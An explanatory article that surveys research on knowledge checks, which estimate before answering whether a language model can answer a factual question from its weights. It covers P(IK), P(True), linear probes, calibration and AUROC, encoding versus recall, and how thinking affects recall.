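# Checking a Language Model's Own Knowledge Before It Writes an Answer

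## What is a knowledge check, and where does it come in producing an answer?

In a knowledge check, also called parametric probing, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) estimates whether it can answer a question correctly from its training alone, before it writes the answer. This is useful because language models write as fluently about things they never learned as about things they learned well, so readers often can't tell the difference. With a reliable check, a system could let the model answer when it knows enough, and otherwise search for documents or decline to answer.

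### How facts get into a model, and how inventions do

A language model is a large neural network. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns input text into output text. Developers set most of them by training the network to predict enormous amounts of text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors, gives the standard training objective, which is to minimise the sum of −log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). This penalises the network for giving low probability to the token that came next. A network that has to continue "The capital of France is" does better if its weights somehow encode the answer, so the weights come to hold a great deal of factual knowledge without anyone entering facts one by one.

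Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, without documents in the prompt or a search tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, writes the probability of an answer a to a question q as P(a | q) when the model relies on parametric knowledge. For a system that retrieves documents, it averages P(a | q, d) over the documents d, weighting each by how likely the retriever is to return it. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study that follows facts from training text to output, describes parametric knowledge as something the network reconstructs each time it runs, so the model does not look facts up as a database would. A model can also fail to state a fact that is stored in its weights.

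Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small language model on synthetic biographies, in which each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned general statistics, such as how often each city appears as a birthplace. Its performance then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. After that, it began to link particular people to particular facts, and at the same time it began making overconfident predictions about people who had never appeared in its training. The model had only 44 million parameters, but earlier work suggests that such small models store facts in much the same way as large ones.

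Those overconfident predictions are a simple case of hallucination (some authors prefer "confabulation"), a fluent statement presented as fact that is false or has no basis. Ordinary next-token prediction is enough to cause it. After the words "is a native of", the network must spread its probability over possible next tokens, and place names will get most of it whether or not the weights hold anything about the person. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, adds that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a fact like a pet's birthday follows no pattern that a model could learn.

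According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that article, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model that has completed only this first stage of training to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead, although the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing.

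### From question to answer

A system with a knowledge check goes through four steps:

1. It receives the user's question.
2. It asks the model whether it knows the answer, without yet asking for the answer.
3. It decides what to do, typically by comparing the model's reply with a threshold.
4. It has the model compose the text that the user reads, a step called answer synthesis, or it searches or declines instead.

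Designs differ mostly in the second step. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), the model gives a "feeling of knowing" score between 0 and 1 with a short reason, and the prompt forbids any calculation or partial answer. In *AdaSearch* (2025), a paper on when a model should use a search engine, the model is prompted to say yes or no to whether its own knowledge is sufficient. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to do the later steps in a single run. It reasons briefly, commits to yes or no, and then either answers or explains what knowledge is missing.

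Adam Kalai, the first author of the hallucination paper, is a computer scientist at OpenAI whom few people outside the field have heard of. He and his colleagues report asking three chatbots in May 2025, without web search, for the title of his dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek's model answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years are wrong; the dissertation is from 2001. Each title would pass for a real machine learning thesis, which is about what one would expect from a network that has learned the usual pattern of such titles but not this particular one.

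With a check, the system would first ask the model whether it knows the title. If the model gives a score of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the system doesn't ask it to write out a title. Instead, the system either tells the user that the model doesn't know or fetches a library record and answers from that. If the model gives 0.9, the user still gets the invented title, even though it passed a check. How well the check works depends on how accurate the judgement in the second step is.

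Those two scores are made up, but researchers have measured real ones. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study at the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before any answer is proposed. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" their largest model gave 18%. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, it gave 78%. The rise is sensible, but the second figure no longer measures parametric knowledge, so a check on the weights has to run without the documents.

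The same study also used P(True), a later check in which the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. This check is harder in one respect because, as Kadavath and colleagues note, models tend to find their own answers plausible.

Adding "if you know" to a question does not replace a separate knowledge check. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday, as day and month, only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. The condition and the request were in a single instruction, and the system had no step between judging and writing where it could have withheld the date.

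### Two meanings of "probing"

Researchers use the word "probing" for two different operations, which causes some confusion. One is to ask the model in words and read its reply. The other is to read the model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces while the model processes a text. Ye and colleagues call the first behavioural and the second internal, and apply both to the same models.

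The usual tool for the second kind is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of trivia questions through a model and recorded its activations at the last token of each question, before it had produced any of its answer. They then let the model answer and marked its answers right or wrong. They averaged the activations over the questions it got right, μ_right, and over those it got wrong, μ_wrong. The difference, w = μ_right − μ_wrong, is a direction in the space of activations. For a new question, the probe's score is how far the model's activations lie along w, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and a high score predicts a right answer.

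This procedure doesn't involve asking the model about its knowledge. It requires access to the network's internals, which a company's customers normally lack, and graded answers to train on. Kadavath and colleagues' method of measuring P(IK) is closer to this kind of probing than to questioning the model, because the number comes from an extra output attached to the network, and they adjusted the whole network to make that output accurate.

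The two kinds of check can give quite different results for the same model. On questions drawn from academic texts in the training data, Ye and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, judged its own answers correctly only 28% of the time, while a linear probe on its activations scored 80%. In the 32-billion version, the model's own verdicts scored 84% and the probe 71%. A result about linear probes therefore may not hold for a model's own verdicts.

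### Four outcomes, two of them errors

To check whether the model was right about knowing the answer, researchers also ask it the question and mark its answer. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, do this in two independent conversations, one for "do you know?" and one for the question. In practice, "knows" then means "answers correctly", so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. The model can say that it knows or that it doesn't, and its answer can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The names for the two errors come from Fu and colleagues.

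| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says it knows | The user gets a correct answer | Illusion: the user gets a false answer that has passed the check |
| Model says it does not know | Omission: the system withholds a correct answer, or pays for a search it did not need | The system is right to decline or search |

An illusion harms the user more than an unchecked hallucination would if the check has made them trust the system. An omission is less dramatic, but it can be common. Park and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT 5.2 on trivia questions and found that it was wrong about 12% of the time after reporting that it knew the answer, but right 54% of the time after reporting that it did not. A system that declined to answer whenever the model reported not knowing would therefore have withheld more right answers than wrong ones.

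How to weigh the two errors depends on the application, but the exchange can be very favourable. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. A newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 26% wrong, and its share of right answers fell only from 24% to 22%. (The models differ in other ways too, so not all of this is due to declining.)

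The obvious score for a check is the share of questions that fall in the two correct cells. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, uses this score. It is seriously flawed because, as Park and colleagues point out, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly can score 90% by saying "yes, I know" every time. In their own results, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had self-reports that matched the outcome 90.7% of the time, the highest match of any model they tested, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by saying yes every time.

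### Two measures of confidence

Most studies therefore ask for a degree of confidence and judge it with two other measures. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name from signal detection.)

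Suppose a model is asked ten questions. It assigns five of them a confidence of 0.9 and answers four of those correctly. It assigns the other five a confidence of 0.3 and answers one correctly.

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by each group's share of the questions. Accuracy is 4/5 = 0.8 in the first group and 1/5 = 0.2 in the second. The model is a little overconfident in both groups, with a gap of 0.1 in each, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1.

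For the AUROC, pair every right answer with every wrong one. There are five of each, which makes 25 pairs:

- In 16 pairs the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.3, and each counts as 1.
- In 8 pairs the two have the same confidence, and each counts as a half.
- In 1 pair the right answer has 0.3 and the wrong one 0.9, which counts as 0.

The total is 16 + 4 = 20, and 20/25 = 0.8.

If the model gives the same answers, five of them right, but a confidence of 0.5 on all ten questions, its calibration error is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so the confidences can't help decide which questions to answer. If it instead gives 0.95 to the first five and 0.85 to the rest, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.65 and the calibration error rises to 0.4, but the AUROC stays at its original 0.8 because the order has not changed. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large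 Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) shows a milder real case, in which the older model GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions while its confidence was well above its accuracy.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same point with two imaginary models. Model A's confidence is always 90%, and it is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and its confidence is 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. B's calibration error is 0.16 and A's is zero, yet only B's confidence helps identify the wrong answers.

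According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, developers can often fix poor calibration by rescaling the confidences afterwards, but improving the ranking usually requires changing the model or its training. In the overconfident version of the example, a developer with enough marked answers could remove the calibration error by replacing 0.95 with 0.8 and 0.85 with 0.2. The one wrong answer in the first group would still have the same confidence as the four right ones, so no threshold could reject it without also rejecting them.

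## When does a model know a fact, and what helps it recall one?

Researchers who score a knowledge check usually count a question as known if the model answers it correctly once. But the same model can give different answers when asked again, and rewording the question can also change whether it answers correctly. Whether a model is right to report that it doesn't know can therefore depend on how researchers define knowing.

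### What counts as knowing

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of knowledge that models hold but don't express, gives several reasons to distrust a single answer. The answer depends on the question's wording and on how the system picks tokens. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, can produce a wrong answer even when a right one is more probable as a whole, because it fixes the first token before computing the rest.

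The share of correct answers over repeated samples is more informative than a single answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), a paper on training models to say "I don't know", uses five samples per question, each with a different set of worked examples in the prompt. On a set of general questions, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, got 48% wrong all five times and 12% right all five times. The remaining 40% had mixed results, so a single answer to one of those questions could have been right or wrong. The measured shares also depend on how answers are marked. When a program looked for an exact match with the reference answer, instead of another language model judging the meaning, the share of questions with no right answers rose from 48% to 67%.

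*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, which applies to a fact rather than a single question. One of its facts is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for the bassist, who is named after the band in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the band. Each question has two wordings, one close to the source and one conversational. The model answers each of the four versions eight times, and it counts as knowing the fact only if more than half of its answers to each version are right.

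Suppose a model answers each of the four questions eight times and gets 8, 7, 3 and 5 answers right. Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model knows the fact. Over all four questions, 23 of its 32 answers (72%) are correct. By the standard of Calderon and colleagues, it doesn't know the fact, because it answered the third question correctly less than half the time.

The share works best for a knowledge check on one user's question, because the check has to estimate how likely the next answer is to be right. The stricter standard is better for other purposes, such as deciding whether a model will handle a fact reliably wherever it comes up. Neither explains why a model fails, and what a system should do next depends on the reason.

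### Encoding and recall

A model can answer wrongly because its weights don't hold the fact, or because they do but the model fails to recall it from the question. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, but can't name the band when asked who first played at that club. Search would help in both cases, but more time to think should help mainly in the second.

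The researchers couldn't inspect the weights of commercial models, so they tested whether a model had encoded a fact by recreating the conditions under which it probably learned it. They gave the model the start of a Wikipedia article (116 words on average), cut off just before the answer. In one task, the model continues the text. In the other, it answers a question placed after the same text. In the Love and Money example, the text for the first task ends with "along with bassist".

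Let c be the number of a model's answers to a question q that the grader marks correct, and i the number it marks incorrect. The grade for the question is

g(q) = c / (c + i).

The model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the Wikipedia text. It *knows* the fact if g(q) > 0.5 on all four questions without that text.

"Thinking" here means text that a model generates before its answer, either because its developers trained it to do so or because the prompt asks it to reason step by step. Calderon and colleagues tested encoding without thinking, so that a model couldn't work the answer out from other facts. They tested knowing with and without it. Combining the results gives five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for three of their models:

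| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

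The facts come from WikiProfile, a benchmark that the team built from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked facts with a single, hard-to-guess answer, wrote the questions, and used web search to discard ambiguous ones. The researchers then checked by hand the facts on which the strongest models had all failed at least one question. This left 2,150 facts with ten tasks each: the two encoding tasks, the four questions, and a multiple-choice version of each question. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI did every task eight times with thinking and eight times without, producing more than four million answers.

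The strongest models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts (the paper's introduction says 25 to 33%, but the results section's figures agree better with the table). With thinking, they failed to recall 11 to 12%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but didn't know directly. For GPT-5, these made up 33.7% of all the facts, and thinking recovered 64% of them, or 21.5 percentage points. Thinking recovered at most 20% of the facts that the models didn't encode, which suggests that it mainly helps a model recall facts it already encodes.

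Prompting a model to reason step by step helped less when the model hadn't been specially trained to think. It recovered about 34% of such facts in GPT-4.1 and 21% in Gemma 3 27B, the largest of Google's open Gemma 3 models, according to the paper. These models also differ from the others in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to think.

Making a model larger helped encoding more than recall. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Rarity hurt recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

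The direction of the question also affected recall. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce. None of the 104 statistical comparisons between the two wordings showed a significant difference.

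Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because a model has to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoding a fact but all four questions to count as knowing it. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it encoded, even though these questions have the same answers as the encoding tasks. Still, a hundred words of context may help a model guess an answer as well as recall it, despite the effort to exclude guessable answers. Wikipedia is also an unusually favourable source, since developers tend to give it a prominent place in the training data, so a figure like 95% may not hold for, say, local court records.

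A fact may not be stored in one place in the weights. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a study of models' internals, found that the same fact relies on different parameters in different tasks. If so, a model that completes a Wikipedia sentence has encoded the fact in a form that works for completing sentences. When it fails to answer a question about that fact, the reason may be partly that it hasn't encoded the fact in the form the question needs. "Encoded" is then a useful label for how a model behaves under strong prompting, but it doesn't quite describe a yes-or-no property of the weights.

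### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measure how well a model knows the answer to a question by scoring a list of candidate answers, some right and some wrong. The degree of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score computed from its activations yields a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities.

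One of the questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives three scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B for each of six candidate answers. Two are right and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
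| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

When asked who makes the bus, the model would mostly answer BMW. P(True), the model's own estimate of whether each candidate answer is correct, puts both right answers near the top but ties one of them with the wrong answer "BMW Group". The linear probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the model never produced the answer "Volvo Buses".

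In the full experiment, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. K averaged 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the candidates by hand, and the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

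The probe can rank an answer first without giving it a high score. It gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465, so a system that required at least 0.5 would have rejected it. The probe also has to be given the right answer before it can rank it first. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to pick the best of each model's own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had been added to the list. Most of the hidden knowledge therefore doesn't reach the user, and a knowledge check that reported it as known would let a wrong answer through.

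An earlier study, *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), looked for unexpressed knowledge in a model's output probabilities. It describes a model that answers "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington state but also gives "Olympia" a high probability. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B's most probable token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, while at least one of its top five tokens matched 57.9% of the time. Some of that increase must be coincidence, because the researchers counted a token as a match if it shared any three consecutive letters with the answer.

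In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model finish. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in each of 16 open models. Random tokens made the models less accurate, as did plausible but wrong tokens in checks on Llama 3.1.

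The cue gives away information, as a first letter does in a crossword. To separate this effect from recall, Sok and colleagues compared right first tokens with wrong ones that began the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned the same probability. The models continued more confidently from the right tokens, which suggests that they recognised them. But trying different first characters without using the right answer barely improved accuracy, because the models favoured the wrong beginnings they had generated themselves.

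Training can bring some of these answers to the surface. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for correct answers given without thinking, and tested them on facts that hadn't appeared in that training. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms on average. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2% to 46.4%. The researchers also looked at questions that the models had initially got wrong, and counted how often the right answer had turned up in 128 samples before training:

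- If it had appeared 65 times or more, training fixed about 84% of the errors.
- If it had appeared 9 to 16 times, training fixed about 52%.
- If it had never appeared, training fixed 6 to 13%.

Before this training, the models could usually produce the same facts if given 256 attempts, so training mostly turned rare right answers into first choices. Some of the corrections in the last group may just be better guesses. None of the models improved meaningfully on SimpleQA, where they started at around 4 or 5%. A model that misses a fact may therefore be able to produce it after a slight adjustment to its weights, but this seems to work poorly where the model hardly ever gives right answers to begin with.

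### From recitation to thinking

Researchers had models recall relevant text before answering even before there were models trained to think. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the model to a student asked for the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but may well have memorised 3.1415926535 and can count along the digits. Likewise, a model has learned from passages and not from questions, so the method has it first recite a passage on the topic from memory and then use it to answer.

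On Natural Questions, sampling 20 recitations per question and taking the most common answer raised the share of exactly correct answers from 31.5% to 35.8% for OpenAI's Codex, and from 25.8% to 28.7% for Google's PaLM 62B. Some of that gain may come from the voting, since the models answered only once when they didn't recite. The comparison is fairer on questions that require combining several facts, because both methods used 20 samples and a vote. PaLM scored 26.5% on these with recitation and 23.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

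In Sun and colleagues' error analysis on trivia questions, the open model UL2 gave the right final answer about 81% of the time when the passage it recited contained that answer, and 21% of the time when it didn't. These rates are calculated from the paper's counts. Harder questions probably make both the passage and the answer worse, so the passage alone may not explain the difference. Sun and colleagues warn that when a model recites the wrong facts, the answering step can't detect this and tends to produce a wrong answer.

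Models trained to think produce such reminders without special prompting. Why this helps isn't obvious, because a question like "Who is the author of this book?" involves no steps to reason through. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently with thinking than without, so the main reason can't be that thinking makes the answers more varied and a right one turns up now and then. In the Gemma 3 models, by contrast, step-by-step prompting made it more likely that at least one of eight answers was right, but less likely that the answers were consistently right.

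*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with thinking switched on and off, sampling 100 answers to each question in each mode. It used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills names into templates such as "Who is [X] married to?" The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more at large k, so it brought out answers that repeated sampling without thinking tended to miss. Questions labelled as complex didn't gain more than simple ones, although only about a tenth of the SimpleQA-Verified questions had that label.

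In one experiment, researchers replaced the thoughts of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to fill the original length, then had the model answer. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised accuracy on a single answer from 20.6% to 26.2% for the SimpleQA-Verified questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% for those from EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less.

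Filler tokens probably help because each one, even if meaningless, gives the network more computation before it answers. In one case, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but after enough filler it gave the correct year, 2018. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

To test whether the content helps as well, the researchers extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking. They removed any that restated the question or linked it to the answer, then gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, clearly more than meaningless text of the same length did.

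When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking first, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With filler text it named the seventh king, and with a list of the earlier kings it correctly named Birendra. The researchers call this *factual priming* and compare it to the way one concept makes related ones easier for people to recall. A list of nine kings comes close to giving away the tenth, but lists of related facts still led to more correct answers than filler after the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

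How much recalled facts and extra computation each contribute depends on whether the measure uses many samples or a single answer. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to recalled facts, which fits their results for many samples. For a single answer, ordinary thinking reached 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only slightly above the 26.2% and 55.4% with filler, though the thinking scores come from slightly smaller sets of questions. Extra computation may therefore account for most of the benefit when a system samples only one answer.

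### When the recalled facts are false

A model can hallucinate in its thoughts as easily as in its answers. Gekhman and colleagues had another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to web search, check every fact in the thinking text for each of the 100 samples per question. They then compared samples in which all the facts were true with samples that contained at least one false fact:

| | Final answer right, all recalled facts true | Final answer right, at least one false |
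|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These differences overstate the harm, because a model that knows little about a topic is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared samples from the same question. They used only questions with at least ten samples containing true facts and ten containing false ones, and plotted the share of right answers after false facts against the share after true ones. The fitted line should have a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

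If the line runs close to the origin, a slope of 0.84 means that if the model gets a question right 50% of the time after true facts, it gets the same question right about 42% of the time after a false one. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table. The real gap may be smaller still, because some shares are based on as few as ten samples, and random variation in them also pulls the fitted slope below 1. A false fact may also just be a sign that a particular attempt was going badly. Given how strongly true facts help, it seems plausible that false facts themselves do some harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

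### Should a knowledge check allow thinking?

Some checks require the model to say whether it knows the answer before it works on the question. Suppose such a check perfectly predicts which facts GPT-5 can recall without thinking. Out of 1,000 facts like those in WikiProfile, about 616 would pass. If the model may think when it writes the answer, it would get roughly another 215 right, all of which the check would have rejected. If the model has to answer immediately, the check would make no mistakes. The definition of "knowing" a fact therefore needs to match the conditions under which the model will answer.

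A check without thinking would miss some kinds of facts more than others. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts but only 11.3 for popular ones. It also helped GPT-5 more with reverse questions than with direct ones. A check without thinking would therefore most often underrate the model on obscure topics, where users are also least able to supply the answer.

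Letting the model think during the check would recover many of these facts, but it would also let the model write down false ones. If that text stays in the conversation, it can lead the model to a wrong answer, as errors in a draft can. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that keeping only samples whose recalled facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. However, they used web search to identify those samples, and a system that can search the web could look up the answer instead.

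A system could instead run a quick check first and let the model think only when direct recall looks doubtful. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested needed thinking to recall 10 to 20% of the facts, so thinking on every question would use a lot of computation on facts the model could have recalled at once. But they point out that the model would have to recognise that its first answer isn't good enough before doing the extra work.

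## How is a model asked whether it knows?

A knowledge check has to produce a result that a program can compare with a threshold. The simplest way is to ask the model in words and use the word or number it writes. A developer can also look at the probabilities the model gives to possible replies, train an extra output to predict success, or have the model answer several times and see how often the answers agree. Some of these checks run before the model proposes an answer and others after, which affects what they measure.

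### A yes-or-no question

Park and colleagues give the model a question along with a prompt that begins "Do you know the answer to the following question?" The prompt tells the model to return only "Yes" if it knows the answer and is sure, and only "No" if it doesn't know or is uncertain.

A single word gives the developer no threshold to adjust, which is a problem if the model is too cautious or too bold. Llama 3.2 3B said yes to only 15% of trivia questions but answered 54% of them correctly. To get a finer score, Park and colleagues use the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

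D = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.5, with the rest spread over other tokens, D is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The model would most likely write "No", but a developer who knows the model is too cautious could set the threshold for D at 0.3 and let it answer.

People who ask "Do you know who wrote it?" usually want the name, and a model can take the question that way too. Park and colleagues give an example in which a model admitted ignorance when they asked it a hard question directly, but invented a detailed answer when they first asked, "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it didn't know when they asked whether it knew.

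The yes-or-no prompt in *AdaSearch* has the model reason step by step, then write its reply between two markers that a program can find. The reasoning lets a developer see why the model answered no. For example, one model replied that it couldn't give Javier Alva Orlandini's occupation because it had no information about him. When the researchers had it answer from memory anyway, it correctly answered "politician" but described him as Mexican, when he is Peruvian. The usual scoring would count that "no" as an omission, although the model seems to have been guessing.

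### An "I don't know" option

Park and colleagues also tested a prompt that combines the check with the answer. They asked the model for the answer in keywords and added, "If you don't know the answer, just return 'I don't know'." They counted that reply as a no and any other reply as a yes.

Giving the model the option to say it doesn't know takes only one call, but it doesn't show how confident the model is. The model may also choose that option on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, answered 42.9% of questions correctly without the option and 38.2% with it.

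Models may choose an option like "none of the above" too rarely. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last choice in multiple-choice questions with that option. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against choosing it, and its accuracy fell considerably. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help. That model had only learned to predict text, so the result may not apply to today's chatbots, whose developers can train them to decline.

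### A score or a percentage

"Feeling of knowing" is a psychology term for a person's sense that they could retrieve something from memory. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* uses a prompt that requests a gut feeling and forbids solving the problem. The model returns a score from 0 to 1, a reason, and a short topic label, in a fixed format that leaves little room for a draft answer.

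A stated percentage works in much the same way on a different scale. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a multiple of 10% from 0% to 100%. They hoped the trained model would then need only a few examples in the prompt to handle new kinds of questions. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they dropped the method, though they thought it worth returning to. Later models can give such scores without special training, and the feeling-of-knowing prompt relies on this.

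Models use such scales differently, so *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* converts the scores separately for each model. The researchers collected a feeling-of-knowing score before each answer and another score after it on 100 reasoning problems. They then graded the answers and fitted a small classifier that uses both scores to estimate the probability that an answer is right. For the open model GPT-OSS, the calibration error was 0.495 for the score before answering, 0.408 for the score after, and 0.056 for the classifier's estimate.

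### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and P(IK) in 2022, and many later checks are variations on one of these. Their work started with multiple-choice questions, on which large models gave well-calibrated probabilities as long as each choice was labeled with a letter. The model only had to compare the given choices and assign probabilities to a few single tokens.

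An open question has no such list. A model that knows the first US president may split its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions, so a low probability for any one of them doesn't mean that it is unsure. Kadavath and colleagues solved this by turning the open question into a choice between two letters:

1. The model answers the question, for example with "George Washington".
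2. A new prompt shows the question and this proposed answer, followed by "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False".
3. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

The model doesn't have to write anything in the last step. It also can't normally tell that the proposed answer is its own.

The researchers tested this on trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, programming, and LAMBADA, a task in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was often close to 50% and poorly calibrated, although right answers still tended to get higher values than wrong ones. Adding examples mainly improved the calibration and had less effect on this ranking.

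Models of every size were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when smaller models had written them, perhaps because a model judges its own mistakes to be correct.

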